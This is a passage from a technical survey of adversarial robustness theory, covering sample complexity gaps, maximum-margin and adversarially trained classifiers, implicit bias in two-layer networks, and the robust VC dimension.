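With d = 100 million, σ = 50, r = 1/4 and a θ with entries ±1, one example gives a standard loss of about 0.00003 and a robust loss of nearly 1, which is worse than the 1/2 of a classifier that always gives the same label. The robust loss falls below 1/2 after slightly more than 100 examples and below 1 percent after about 120. With d = 10,000 and σ = 5, one example gives about the same standard loss, and three examples bring the robust loss down to 0.5 percent. The gap between the number of examples needed for low standard loss and for low robust loss grows without limit as d increases, but it is small when d is as low as 10,000.

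These numbers agree with the perceptron bound for data with extra margin. If we leave out examples of negligible probability, the Gaussian data have a robust margin of order √d and a diameter of order σ√d. The squared robust aspect ratio ρ_r² is therefore of order σ², which is √d here. In this model, the dimension enters the bound through the diameter.

### The posterior argument

The lower bound in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* covers every learner. Its proof draws the entries of θ from independent standard normal distributions and exchanges the averages over θ and the sample, as in the classical argument. With the sample fixed, four steps remain:

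1. The posterior for θ is a normal distribution with mean m = (y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ)/(n + σ²) and the same variance in every coordinate.
2. Given the sample, a new positive example has a normal distribution centered at m. A new negative example has one of the same shape centered at −m.
3. If no entry of m is larger than r in absolute value, the adversary can subtract m from every positive example and add m to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centered at 0.
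4. Any classifier labels half of these shifted examples wrongly, because each shifted input is equally likely to come from either class.

The expected robust loss is therefore at least half the probability that every entry of m is within r of zero. Over random samples, the entries of m have variance n/(σ² + n), and the largest of the d entries in absolute value is about √(2 ln d) standard deviations from zero. This distance is less than r as long as n is less than about r²σ²/(2 ln d), which is of order r²√d/ln d. Below this sample size, the bound is close to 1/2. No lower bound could be higher, because a constant classifier has a robust loss of 1/2.

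With d = 100 million, σ = 50 and r = 1/4, every learner with four examples has an expected robust loss of at least 0.48. With five, the lower bound drops to about 0.06. Averaging needed about 120 examples for a θ with entries ±1, and the logarithm accounts for most of the difference.

The adversary in this proof uses one shift for each class and can compute it from the sample without knowing the classifier. The same perturbation therefore works against every classifier trained on that sample. Schmidt and colleagues connect this to the observation that perturbations made for one neural network often fool another.

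The posterior depends on the sample only through the sum of the yᵢxᵢ, which gives every example the same weight wherever it lies. On the segments, only two examples next to a gap determined the posterior. In the Gaussian model, every additional example helps the learner because it averages out some of the noise in all d coordinates.

### Binary inputs and a nonlinear way out

Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model with binary inputs, the Bernoulli model, designed to resemble images of handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly close to black or white. The entries of θ are +1 or −1, and each coordinate xᵢ equals yθᵢ with probability 1/2 + τ and −yθᵢ otherwise. If τ is a large enough multiple of d^(−1/4), the weight vector w = yx from a single example again has a standard loss below 1 percent. For d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, the score of a new example has a mean of 400 and a standard deviation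 of about 100.

Linear classifiers are fragile in this model. Even w = θ has an average score of only 2τd, and the adversary can lower it by rd. A radius of 2τ, or 0.2 in the example, is enough to cancel the average, even though every coordinate is −1 or +1. Learning θ also takes many examples. Each one moves the log odds for the sign of θᵢ up or down by only about 4τ, so most signs remain uncertain until n is of order 1/τ², which is √d. From this, Schmidt and colleagues derived a lower bound of order r²d/ln d for learners that return linear classifiers. At a radius r of order τ, that is again about √d examples, up to the logarithmic factor.

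A nonlinear classifier avoids this bound by replacing each coordinate of the input with its sign and then applying the linear classifier learned from one example. Whenever the radius r is below 1, taking signs undoes the adversary's changes, so the robust loss equals the standard loss and one example is enough. Schmidt and colleagues saw a similar benefit from thresholding in their experiments on digit images.

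Accuracy takes about the same number of samples in both models, but only the Gaussian model requires every kind of learner to use more samples for robustness. In the binary model, a learner can use the fact that the data lie on the corners of a cube, which are at least 2 apart in the ℓ_∞ norm. The same kind of information about possible inputs also helped the semi-supervised learners of Attias and colleagues.

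### Standard and robust signal-to-noise ratios

Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, worked out how fast the robust loss approaches its minimum in a more general Gaussian model. The class centers are μ and −μ, both classes have the same unknown covariance matrix Σ, and the adversary may use any norm. Two quantities describe the difficulty:

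s_std = 2√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)

s_rob = the smallest value of 2√((μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z)) over all z with ‖z‖ ≤ r.

The usual signal-to-noise ratio, s_std, is the distance between the centers in units of the spread. The robust version, s_rob, is the same ratio after the adversary moves both centers toward each other by its best shift z. The smallest standard loss any classifier can achieve is L_std = Φ̄(s_std/2), and the smallest robust loss is L_rob = Φ̄(s_rob/2). A linear classifier with weight vector Σ⁻¹(μ − z) achieves L_rob.

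Two distributions with the same s_std can have very different values of s_rob. In an example from Dan and colleagues, Σ is the identity matrix and an ℓ_∞ adversary has radius r = 6/√d. Every entry of the first distribution's center is 6/√d, and the second distribution's center is (6, 0, …, 0). Both vectors have length 6, so L_std is about one in a billion for both distributions. In the first, the adversary can move both class centers to the origin, so L_rob is 1/2. In the second, the adversary can shorten the only nonzero entry by 6/√d, so L_rob is Φ̄(6 − 6/√d), which stays close to one in a billion when d is large.

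The learner of Dan and colleagues imitates the best classifier:

1. Estimate μ by the average of yᵢxᵢ and Σ by the sample covariance matrix.
2. Find the shift z within the allowed radius that minimizes the robust ratio for these estimates.
3. Return the linear classifier with weight vector Σ⁻¹(μ − z), using the estimates throughout.

Schmidt and colleagues used the average of yᵢxᵢ alone, which converges to μ. A classifier with weight vector μ gives some weight to coordinates that the adversary can cancel completely, and in general its robust loss does not approach L_rob. Subtracting the shift removes these coordinates when Σ is the identity.

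Dan and colleagues measure the excess robust loss, which is a classifier's robust loss minus L_rob. For their learner it is at most of order

s_rob · e^(−s_rob²/8) · d/n,

and they prove a lower bound with the same dependence on d and n and the same leading term in the exponent.

The exponential factor measures how much data lies at distance r from the boundary. This is easiest to see on a line. Suppose the two classes have variance 1 and centers c − m and c + m, where the learner knows m but has to estimate c. If its threshold is off by b, the excess robust loss is about

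½ (m − r) φ(m − r) b²,

where φ is the standard normal density. The first-order terms cancel, because a small move of the threshold saves as many examples in one class as it loses in the other. Averaging locates c with a squared error of about 1/n, which gives an excess of (m − r)φ(m − r)/(2n). For m = 3, r = 1 and n = 100, the excess is about 0.0005, while L_rob is 0.023.

The single segment with a gap exactly 2r wide also had a rate of 1/n, but without an exponential factor of this kind.

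### The ratio of the best losses

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used these rates to explain how their own result differs. They rewrote the excess robust loss as order L_rob·d/n and the excess standard loss as order L_std·d/n, ignoring factors that matter less than the main exponential term. The dimension is in both rates, so the ratio between them is

L_rob / L_std.

Robust learning is harder by a factor of d only if the best robust loss is d times the best standard loss. On linearly r-separable data both losses are zero, so their ratio does not explain the lower bound of order d/n on the parallel segments.

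Moving the Gaussian classes further apart does not remove the difference. On the line with r = 1, the ratio L_rob/L_std is about 17 for m = 3 and about 290 for m = 6, but at m = 6 both losses are below one in a million. Suppose L_rob is about 1/n. A sample of n examples then contains on average only one on which the best robust classifier fails, so the sample may look r-separable. Substituting 1/n for L_rob gives an excess robust loss of order

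(1/n) · (d/n) = d/n².

For d = 100 and n = 1,000,000, this is 10⁻¹⁰, compared with about 10⁻⁴ from the rate d/n and 10⁻⁶ for L_rob itself. With this many samples, the learner's uncertainty about the classifier adds little to the unavoidable loss L_rob.

This explanation fits the rates of Dan and colleagues better than the original √d gap. The 2018 and 2020 results apply to different sample sizes, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the later one a strict generalization of the earlier one. The 2020 guarantees hold as n grows, and the learner has to invert a sample covariance matrix, which requires more than d examples. The √d gap appears with far fewer examples. For d = 100 million, σ = 50 and r = 1/4, the best standard and robust losses are both practically zero, and the factor e^(−s_rob²/8) is less than e^(−10,000). Yet every learner with four examples has a robust loss near one half,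 because four examples give a poor estimate of θ. A ratio of optimal losses does not measure this estimation error.

The early Gaussian gap therefore does not depend on how often the classes overlap. It still differs from the effect on the segments because it ends abruptly. For a θ with entries ±1, the averaging learner has a robust loss of 12 percent after 110 examples and 0.2 percent after 120, whereas a robust loss of order d/n falls only in inverse proportion to the sample size.

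### Unlabeled data in the Gaussian model

Most of the examples that the Gaussian learner needs can be unlabeled. It needs only as many labels as standard accuracy requires. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* for self-training, in which an accurate classifier labels the data used to train a robust one. The later algorithm of Attias and colleagues uses the same approach.

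In the example with 100 million dimensions, one labeled example gives a classifier that mislabels about 3 in 100,000 inputs. This classifier has a more than 99 percent chance of labeling the next 120 inputs without a mistake. Averaging these newly labeled examples then gives practically the same weight vector as averaging 120 examples with true labels, so the robust loss falls below 1 percent. Even a first classifier that mislabeled 1 percent of inputs would do little harm. Each wrong label reverses the sign of one term in the average, and together these reversals would mainly shorten the average's component along θ by about 2 percent.

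*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reached a similar conclusion in a simple statistical setting, where the number of unlabeled examples needed matches the number of labeled examples needed in fully supervised learning, up to a constant factor. As on the single segment, unlabeled points can replace nearly all the labeled ones, but here the useful points can lie anywhere, not just next to a gap.

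### Overlapping classes of unknown shape

If the learner does not know the shape of the classes, averages no longer determine the boundary. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) considers data that fill a d-dimensional unit cube, with a density bounded away from zero. Let η(x) be the probability that an input x has the positive label. The Bayes classifier, which has the smallest standard loss, predicts the more likely label, so its boundary is where η crosses 1/2. Data lie on both sides right up to this boundary.

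Zhang and colleagues compare the robust loss of a classifier f with the standard loss of the Bayes classifier. The difference is at most the sum of two terms and at least half of that sum:

- the excess standard loss of f
- the probability that f gives both labels within distance r of a random input

Their lower bound turns this into a choice between two costs. Consider an interval of length about h on which η is above 1/2 in one part and below it in another. Suppose η differs from 1/2 by about h^β there, where the exponent β describes how smooth η is. A classifier that gives the whole interval one label is wrong on one of the parts, which adds about h · h^β to its standard loss. A classifier that uses both labels has a boundary inside the interval, and the adversary can exploit a strip around it with probability about r. Whatever the classifier does, the interval costs at least about

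min{h^(β+1), r}.

The number of such intervals depends on how often η is close to 1/2. Zhang and colleagues assume that |η − 1/2| ≤ t has probability at most of order t^α. For αβ < 1, this allows about h^(αβ−1) intervals of length h. The two costs are equal at h = r^(1/(β+1)), and the total is then of order

r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

For example, let d = 1, β = 1, α = 1/2 and r = 0.0001. There are about 10 intervals, each of length about 0.01, and together they contribute a term of about 0.001, ignoring constants. Learning from n examples adds a second term of order n^(−1/2), which is also 0.001 when n is one million. More data reduce only the second term. The first remains even if the learner knows the distribution exactly, because it comes from the data near the boundary. If αβ is larger than 1, the first term is of order r.

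The best achievable rate is the sum of the two terms, up to constants. Below the radius at which the terms are equal, 0.0001 in the example, robustness does not change the order of the error. Above that radius, a learner that achieves the best rate for standard loss can be suboptimal for robust loss, because keeping small regions can improve accuracy but hurt robustness. With the same β and α and r = n^(−1/2), the best robust rate is n^(−3/8), but it becomes n^(−1/3) if the learner must also achieve the best standard rate. For a million examples, the second rate is about 1.8 times the first, ignoring constants.

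Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, study how far the decision boundary moves when a learner minimizes robust loss instead of standard loss. They allow classifiers of any shape and assume that the difference between the class densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. The robust boundary then stays within a distance of order r of the Bayes boundary if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and of order √r if it may have corners. Neither order can be improved in general.

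The larger distance comes from rounding off corners. Suppose a piece of size D sticks out of the Bayes region. Removing it lowers accuracy in proportion to D per unit of volume, because the density difference there is about D. It also shortens the boundary, which reduces robust loss in proportion to r/D per unit of volume. Removing the piece is therefore a net gain only while D is below a constant times √r. The two densities are almost equal near the boundary, so the misplaced strip adds little to the standard loss, at most order r² for a smooth boundary and order r for one with corners. Most of the extra loss from requiring robustness comes from examples within r of the boundary, which would be vulnerable even if the boundary did not move.

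The same bounds hold for a classifier that minimizes robust loss on a finite sample, but the sample has to be very large. Up to logarithms and constants, the result of Morris and colleagues requires r^(−3d/2) examples for a boundary with corners and slightly more than r^(−2d) for a smooth one. For r = 0.1 and d = 10, that is 10¹⁵ and 10²⁰ examples. Their proof requires examples in every small ball of the domain, since a boundary of arbitrary shape could pass through any of them. Points near the boundary do matter in this setting, and the learner needs them along the boundary's whole length.

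The problem is smaller when the learned classifier is compared only with linear classifiers. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) gives an algorithm for inputs with mean zero, identity covariance, light tails and a density whose logarithm is concave, such as a standard Gaussian. The labels can be arbitrary. The algorithm's classifier has a standard loss of at most opt + O(ε), where opt is the standard loss of the best linear classifier. A random input has probability at most O(r + ε) of lying within distance r of an input that the classifier labels differently, so the robust loss is at most opt + O(r + ε).

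The term r is normal for a hyperplane through the middle of the data, because under a standard Gaussian about 0.8r of all inputs lie within a small distance r of it. For r = 0.1, that is 8 percent. But the fastest known accurate learners return the sign of a polynomial of degree about 1/ε², and the boundary of a polynomial can pass close to most of the data. For example, the sign of the product of 100 coordinates changes when any one of them changes sign, and about 55 percent of Gaussian inputs have at least one of these coordinates within r = 0.01 of zero.

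The algorithm avoids this in three stages. It first fits a polynomial, constrained so that small random perturbations rarely change its value. To turn the polynomial into labels, it then cuts the space into at most four parts along a random direction and uses a different threshold in each part. Finally, it estimates how often a random perturbation changes each input's label, and reverses the label if this happens too often.

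The sample size and running time are both d raised to the power 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. At ε = 0.1 the exponent is about 100. The sample size is this large because the running time must be polynomial in d for fixed ε. A learner with unlimited computing power needs only about d/ε² examples to find a nearly best linear classifier. From earlier worst-case results, Lange and Vasilyan conclude that any gap between robust and standard learning must be computational. That conclusion depends on taking the worst case over all distributions. On the parallel segments, where a large margin makes accuracy easy, the d/n bound holds even with unlimited computing power.

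## Maximum-margin classifiers that are accurate and not robust

A maximum-margin classifier can label almost every input correctly and still fail under attack, for two reasons. First, a finite sample leaves its boundary slightly out of place, though more examples reduce this error. On the parallel segments, this error alone causes a robust loss of order d/n, because the lower bound also applies to the maximum-margin classifier. Second, the classifier maximizes the Euclidean distance from its boundary to the nearest training points, but the adversary may use a different norm, and more examples do not correct that mismatch.

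As the sample grows, the maximum-margin classifier approaches the hyperplane with the largest margin on the whole distribution. Against an ℓ_∞ adversary, this hyperplane can have a robust loss of 1, even when another hyperplane has a robust loss of 0.

### A classifier that maximizes the wrong distance

Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the input have 10,001 coordinates. The first coordinate equals y and each of the others equals 0.1y. The only possible inputs are a and −a, where a = (1, 0.1, …, 0.1). Once the sample contains both, the maximum-margin classifier has weight vector a and threshold 0, regardless of sample size, and it makes no errors.

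By the formula for the distance to a hyperplane, the ℓ_∞ distance from the data to its boundary is

⟨a, a⟩ / ‖a‖₁ = (1 + 10,000 × 0.01) / (1 + 10,000 × 0.1) = 101/1001,

or about 0.10. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate is just as accurate and has an ℓ_∞ distance of 1, the largest possible.

| Weight vector | Euclidean distance | ℓ_∞ distance | Robust loss at ℓ_∞ radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
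| a (maximum margin) | 10.05 | 0.10 | 1 |
| First coordinate only | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The adversary defeats the maximum-margin classifier on a positive example by lowering every coordinate by 0.5. The first coordinate stays positive, but the 10,000 weak ones drop from 0.1 to −0.4, and the score falls from 101 to −399.5. Against a Euclidean adversary with radius 5, the maximum-margin classifier has a robust loss of 0 and the one-coordinate classifier has a robust loss of 1, so which classifier is more robust depends on the adversary.

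Maximizing the Euclidean margin can reduce ℓ_∞ robustness only by a bounded factor. Since ‖w‖₁ is at most √d‖w‖₂, a Euclidean margin of γ guarantees an ℓ_∞ distance of at least γ/√d. With only two inputs a and −a, the best ℓ_∞ distance is at most (1 + √d)/2 times that of the maximum-margin classifier. This ratio is about 10 in the example. If the weak coordinates equal 0.01y instead of 0.1y, it rises to 50.5, the maximum for this dimension.

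### The margin that training maximizes

On linearly separable data, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the Euclidean maximum-margin classifier, even though the loss has no margin term. Researchers call a training method's tendency to reach a particular solution among equally good ones its implicit bias. Charles and colleagues point out that this bias favors robustness when the attacks are Euclidean.

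AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers into a weighted vote, maximizes a different margin. It converges to the classifier with the largest margin relative to ‖w‖₁, as Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) note in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*. This classifier's decision boundary has the largest ℓ_∞ distance from the data. In the example, the classifier uses only the first coordinate.

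Adversarial training can also correct the mismatch. Suppose the learner attacks the training points within an ℓ_∞ radius of t and then maximizes the Euclidean distance from the attacked points. It looks for the unit vector w with the largest value of

⟨w, a⟩ − t‖w‖₁.

In the example, all entries of a are positive, so the solution is proportional to the vector with entries max(aᵢ − t, 0). For t between 0.1 and 1, the weak coordinates get no weight and only the first coordinate remains. For t = 0.05, every coordinate keeps some weight, and the ℓ_∞ distance is still only about 0.10, which is enough to withstand attacks of radius 0.05 but not attacks that are much stronger.

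Gradient descent on attacked examples finds this solution, called the robust maximum-margin classifier. A 2020 proof by Li and colleagues required a step size of at most order e^(−Θ(√d)), which is extremely small when the dimension d is large. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) improves the convergence rate for ℓ_∞ attacks. Its proof splits the weight vector after t steps into parts parallel and perpendicular to the robust maximum-margin direction and bounds the ratio of their lengths.

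### A perfect fit from too few examples

The robust maximum-margin classifier can do worse than a classifier that fits the training data less closely. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) studies standard Gaussian inputs whose label is the sign of the first coordinate. The adversary can change every coordinate except the first by up to ε (an ℓ_∞ constraint), so the true label never changes. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate therefore has zero robust loss, even though inputs can lie arbitrarily close to its boundary.

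The learner minimizes the average logistic loss on attacked examples plus a penalty λ‖w‖₂². As λ goes to zero, the solution approaches the robust maximum-margin classifier. In simulations with 1,000 examples, 8,000 dimensions and ε = 0.1, reducing λ well past the point where the classifier was robust on every training example increased both the robust loss and the standard loss. Stopping gradient descent early helped in the same way as a larger penalty.

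In the usual form of adversarial training, the adversary may also change the first coordinate, and at ε = 0.1 it can push about 8 percent of the examples across the true boundary, where their labels are wrong. Donhauser and colleagues got similar results when they trained with attacks that leave the first coordinate alone, so the harm does not come from these mislabeled examples. They also derived exact formulas for the losses when n and d grow in a fixed ratio and ε shrinks like 1/√d. These formulas must be solved numerically, and they predict the same benefit from a penalty.

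The robust loss depends strongly on how the classifier's errors are distributed over the coordinates. Suppose a classifier's weight vector is at an angle of 0.1 radians to the true one. Its standard loss is 0.1/π, or about 3.2 percent. With d = 8,000 and ε = 0.1, there are two extreme cases:

- If the error lies in a single coordinate, the adversary can lower the score by only about 0.01, and the robust loss is about 3.6 percent.
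- If the error is a random vector spread over all the other coordinates, the adversary can lower the score by about 0.71, and the robust loss is about 52 percent.

Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that a small penalty leads to the second kind of error. With a large penalty, the weights stay small and the logistic loss is nearly linear, so training maximizes the average margin minus ε times the ℓ₁ norm of the weights that the adversary can exploit. This favors weight vectors with only a few large entries. With a small penalty, the worst-fitting example matters most. A thousand random inputs in 8,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so to raise the smallest margin, the classifier has to add some weight in the direction of each one. In their simulations, the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ rises and falls with the robust loss, which supports this explanation.

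Maximum-margin classifiers can be accurate but not robust mainly because they have too few training examples. If attacks leave the first coordinate unchanged, every wrong direction fails on some training example as n grows, so the robust maximum-margin classifier approaches the true one. The choice of norm worsens the effect of having too few examples, because a vector with many small entries can have a small Euclidean norm and still be vulnerable to ℓ_∞ attacks.

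The effect can also occur in linear regression without a mismatch of norms. Suppose the learner predicts ⟨θ, x⟩, where the true vector θ has length 1, and a Euclidean adversary may move the input only perpendicular to θ. With twice as many dimensions as examples, the shortest vector that fits the data has a squared error of about 0.50, and about 0.77 under attacks of radius 0.4. Multiplying this vector by 0.75 raises the ordinary error to 0.53 but lowers the error under attack to 0.73. Shrinking the vector moves its component along θ further from the correct value, but it also shrinks the perpendicular component, which is the only part the adversary can exploit. The ridge regression penalty, which Donhauser and colleagues analyzed, has much the same effect.

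Wrong training labels can even lower the robust loss of a classifier trained without a penalty. This happens when enough labels are flipped that no classifier fits the sample, so training can no longer reach the robust maximum-margin solution. A penalty of the right size still works better than label noise.

The true classifier in this model fits every example, so fitting them all is not harmful in itself. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) similarly notes that, under earlier theory, other estimators that fit the data perfectly could still be more robust.

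### When the attack hides the signal

Clarysse and colleagues proved that adversarial training on two separated classes can lead to a higher robust loss than ordinary training. The first coordinate of each input equals ym, where y = ±1 is the label, so the classes are 2m apart. The other d − 1 coordinates are standard normal noise. The adversary can move the first coordinate by up to r, where r < m. A classifier that uses only this coordinate has zero robust loss.

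Suppose the learner trains on examples attacked with radius t and returns the maximum-margin classifier. The attack leaves a signal of m − t in the first coordinate. If there are fewer examples than noise coordinates, some direction in the noise also separates the sample perfectly. Let g be the largest margin that the noise alone allows, which is about √((d − 1)/n) when d is much larger than n. A classifier that combines the two with weights cos φ and sin φ has margin

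(m − t) cos φ + g sin φ.

This is largest when the weights on signal and noise are in the ratio (m − t) : g. On new data, the noise direction contributes only a standard normal error, so the robust loss is

Φ̄( (m − r)(m − t) / g ),

where Φ̄ is again the upper tail of the normal distribution. The loss rises with t, so stronger attacks in training always make the classifier less robust in this model.

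Clarysse and colleagues simulated 50 examples in 1,000 dimensions with m = 6, for which g is about 4.5. At r = 4.5, the formula gives a robust loss of about 2 percent for ordinary training and about 31 percent for training with t = 4.5. Training with t = 4.5 also raises the standard loss from almost zero to about 2 percent. The attacks remove three quarters of the signal from the training data, so the classifier relies more on noise that happens to match the labels.

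More examples solve this problem. When n is well above 2(d − 1), or about 2,000 here, the noise can no longer separate the sample. The maximum-margin classifier then uses only the first coordinate, whether or not training includes attacks. The difference between the two training methods also shrinks with very few examples, because ordinary training fails to find the signal too.

The adversary in this model targets the feature that determines the label. Clarysse and colleagues call this a directed attack and extend the theorem to small ℓ₁ attacks, which can concentrate their whole budget on one coordinate. An ℓ_∞ attack changes all coordinates at once. In the example with weak coordinates, training against such attacks removed the weights that made the classifier vulnerable.

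They tested directed attacks on two image datasets:

- Waterbirds contains pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto various backgrounds. When the adversary could brighten or darken the bird, adversarial training increased the robust loss for samples of fewer than 200 images and reduced it for larger ones. When the adversary could blur the bird, it hurt with 20 images and helped with 50.
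- On CIFAR10, a set of small color images in ten classes, the adversary could cover a square of 2 × 2 pixels. Adversarial training again hurt in small samples and helped in large ones.

On CIFAR10, a less exact search for the worst mask during training gave better results when the training set was small, as the theory predicts. Early stopping did not remove the effect.

### Margins measured in a network's parameters

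For neural networks, the margin that training increases is no longer a distance between the data and the boundary. Consider a network with one hidden layer,

N(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ + bⱼ).

Each term is a neuron. The function max(0, z), called ReLU, sets the neuron's output to zero when its input is negative. Let θ be the list of all the weights and thresholds. If gradient descent with infinitely small steps on the logistic loss eventually fits every training example, the direction of θ converges to a stationary point of this problem:

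minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

For a linear classifier without a threshold, this is the ordinary maximum-margin problem. For a network, a short parameter vector does not guarantee a large distance to the boundary.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) illustrates the difference with two networks trained on the d points √d·e₁, …, √d·e_d, half labelled +1 and half −1. Both networks have one neuron per training point, with output weight vⱼ = yⱼ. The first has input weights wⱼ = 2xⱼ/d and bias bⱼ = −1, and the second has wⱼ = xⱼ/d and bⱼ = 0. Both output exactly +1 or −1 on every training point, but the second has smaller parameters.

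In the first network, the threshold keeps the other neurons at zero until a perturbation reaches length √d/2. In the second, the other neurons are exactly at the point where they begin to respond. An adversary can add 4/√d to each of the d/2 coordinates that belong to negative examples. Each negative neuron then contributes −4/d, and together they lower the output from 1 to −1. This perturbation has length 2√2 for every d. For d = 10,000, the first network withstands perturbations of length up to 50, while the second fails at about 2.8.

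Vardi and colleagues proved that every stationary point of the parameter problem has this weakness if the training points have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. An adversary can change the network's output from correct to wrong on all m training points by subtracting a single perturbation z from positive examples and adding it to negative ones. If each class contains a fixed fraction of the points, z has length at most of order √(d/m). Other networks fit the same data and withstand perturbations of order √d.

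The proof uses the fact that at a stationary point, every wⱼ is a weighted sum of training points. A neuron that raises the output has positive weights on positive examples and negative weights on negative ones, and a neuron that lowers the output has the reverse. Let z be a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ. For a positive example, the argument has three steps:

1. The output on every training point is exactly +1 or −1.
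2. Subtracting z does not increase the contribution of any neuron that raises the output. The training points are nearly perpendicular, so each one affects mainly its own term in the sum.
3. Subtracting z increases the input of every neuron that lowers the output. The first part of the step brings these inputs up to zero if they were negative, and the rest lowers the output by at least 2.

The output therefore falls from 1 to −1 or less. For negative examples, the signs are reversed.

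This theorem does not cover large samples. For random points in d dimensions, the sample size m can be at most about √d, up to a logarithmic factor. In experiments with random points and random labels, Vardi and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 dimensions and up to d^1.5 examples. A single small perturbation still changed the network's predicted labels for all the points at or near the smallest margin, which were at least 92 percent of the sample. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

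### Enough data and still not robust

Experiments with random labels can't show how an accurate network behaves on test data, because random labels leave nothing to learn about new inputs. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) instead studies k Gaussian clusters in d dimensions. The cluster centers have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and all the examples in a cluster have the same label. With at least k ln²d training examples, every stationary point of the margin-maximization problem over the network's parameters gives a classifier that is accurate on new data. But if each class has a fixed fraction of the clusters, a single perturbation of order √(d/k) changes the predicted label of nearly every new example. A network with one neuron per cluster and suitable thresholds is accurate and withstands perturbations of length √d/8.

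The size of the perturbation can be explained by a linear classifier with weight vector (1/d) Σ y_q μ_q, where μ_q is the center of cluster q and y_q is its label. Each center has a score of +1 or −1. If the centers are exactly perpendicular, the weight vector has length √(k/d), so each center is at distance √(d/k) from the boundary. The linear classifier is sensitive to changes along all k centers at once, whereas the robust network is sensitive to changes along only one at a time. Frei and colleagues proved that gradient training leads to networks with the same weakness as the linear classifier, although they are nonlinear.

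For d = 1,000,000 and k = 1,000, the linear classifier's boundary is about 32 from each center, although centers of opposite classes are more than 1,400 apart and the robust network withstands perturbations of 125. The theorem requires about 190,000 examples and, at 99 percent confidence, still applies with 10¹⁹, so adding data within this range does not make the trained network robust.

The networks are not robust because the training method keeps the parameters small instead of keeping the boundary far from the data. If the clusters are small, the same examples are also enough for a robust classifier, since the nearest-neighbor rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, is accurate and withstands perturbations of order √d. The attacks are Euclidean, so a mismatch between two norms on the inputs does not explain the failure either. The result covers only two-layer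 networks that fit clean training data perfectly, but it holds for any width and any starting point from which training reaches a small enough loss.

### Activations that favor robust networks

Keeping parameters small favors a fragile network that shares one neuron among clusters over a network with a separate neuron for each. Suppose, ignoring thresholds, that there are K perpendicular cluster centers of length 1, all with positive labels. A neuron with a weight vector of length 1 that points equally toward all the centers has an inner product of 1/√K with each. To output 1 on every center, the length of its weight vector times its outgoing weight must be √K. With a separate neuron for each center, this product is 1 per neuron. If each neuron is rescaled so that the two factors are equal, ½‖θ‖² is the sum of these products. For K = 100, it is 10 for the shared neuron and 100 for the separate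 neurons.

Now suppose the activation cubes the ReLU output and divides it by the squared length of the weight vector, so that doubling the weights still doubles the output. The shared neuron then needs a product of K^(3/2), or 1,000, while the separate neurons still need a total of 100. Cubing also weakens an attack spread over many neurons. A perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over 5,000 negative centers gives each of their neurons an input of about 0.014. The ReLU outputs add up to about 71, but their cubes add up to about 0.014.

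*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) studied the effect of replacing ReLU with a polynomial version of it on clustered data like those of Frei and colleagues. With the polynomial activation, the neurons tend to align with individual cluster centers, and the resulting classifier is accurate and withstands attacks of a constant radius, whereas the ReLU network fails against attacks of a small radius. In experiments on real datasets, shallow networks with the polynomial activation were also much more robust than ReLU networks.

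*On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites another positive result for clustered data, a proof that gradient training learns robust classifiers for orthonormal Gaussian mixtures. Training without adversarial examples can therefore favor robust or fragile networks, depending on how well the architecture suits the structure of the data.

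## Abstract hypothesis classes: when the learner must look outside the class

For some hypothesis classes, every learner that must return a member of the class can fail to find a robust classifier, even when the class contains a perfectly robust one. Linear classifiers do not have this problem, because robust empirical risk minimization finds a nearly robust hyperplane from a number of examples roughly proportional to the dimension. For other classes, a learner may have to combine several hypotheses into a classifier outside the class.

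In the general setting, the adversary can replace an input x with any member of a perturbation set U(x), which can have any shape instead of being a ball of radius r. Below, v is the VC dimension of the class. Unless stated otherwise, we assume that some hypothesis in the class has zero robust loss.

### The robust VC dimension

In *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) extended the VC dimension to robust loss. The robust VC dimension is the size of the largest set of labeled examples such that, for every subset, some hypothesis in the class incurs robust loss on exactly the examples in that subset. If the adversary cannot move any example, this is the ordinary VC dimension. If the robust VC dimension is a finite number k, robust empirical risk minimization comes within ε of the best robust loss in the class after about k/ε² examples, up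 to logarithmic factors, even when no hypothesis is perfectly robust.

For linear classifiers in d dimensions and a norm-bounded adversary, Cullina and colleagues proved that the robust VC dimension is d + 1, the same as the ordinary one. Scale the weight vector w so that its dual norm is 1. The signed distance from an example to the boundary, s = y(⟨w, x⟩ − b), is then a linear function of the d + 1 numbers in w and b. With more than d + 1 examples, the signed distances must satisfy a linear relation

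c₁s₁ + … + c_k s_k = 0

that is the same for every classifier. We can choose its sign so that the coefficients add up to at least zero. Now suppose that some classifier were robust on every example with cᵢ > 0, so that sᵢ > r, and failed on every example with cᵢ < 0, so that sᵢ ≤ r. The sum of the terms cᵢ(sᵢ − r) would then be positive. But by the linear relation this sum equals −r(c₁ + … + c_k), which is at most zero. No classifier can produce this pattern of failures.

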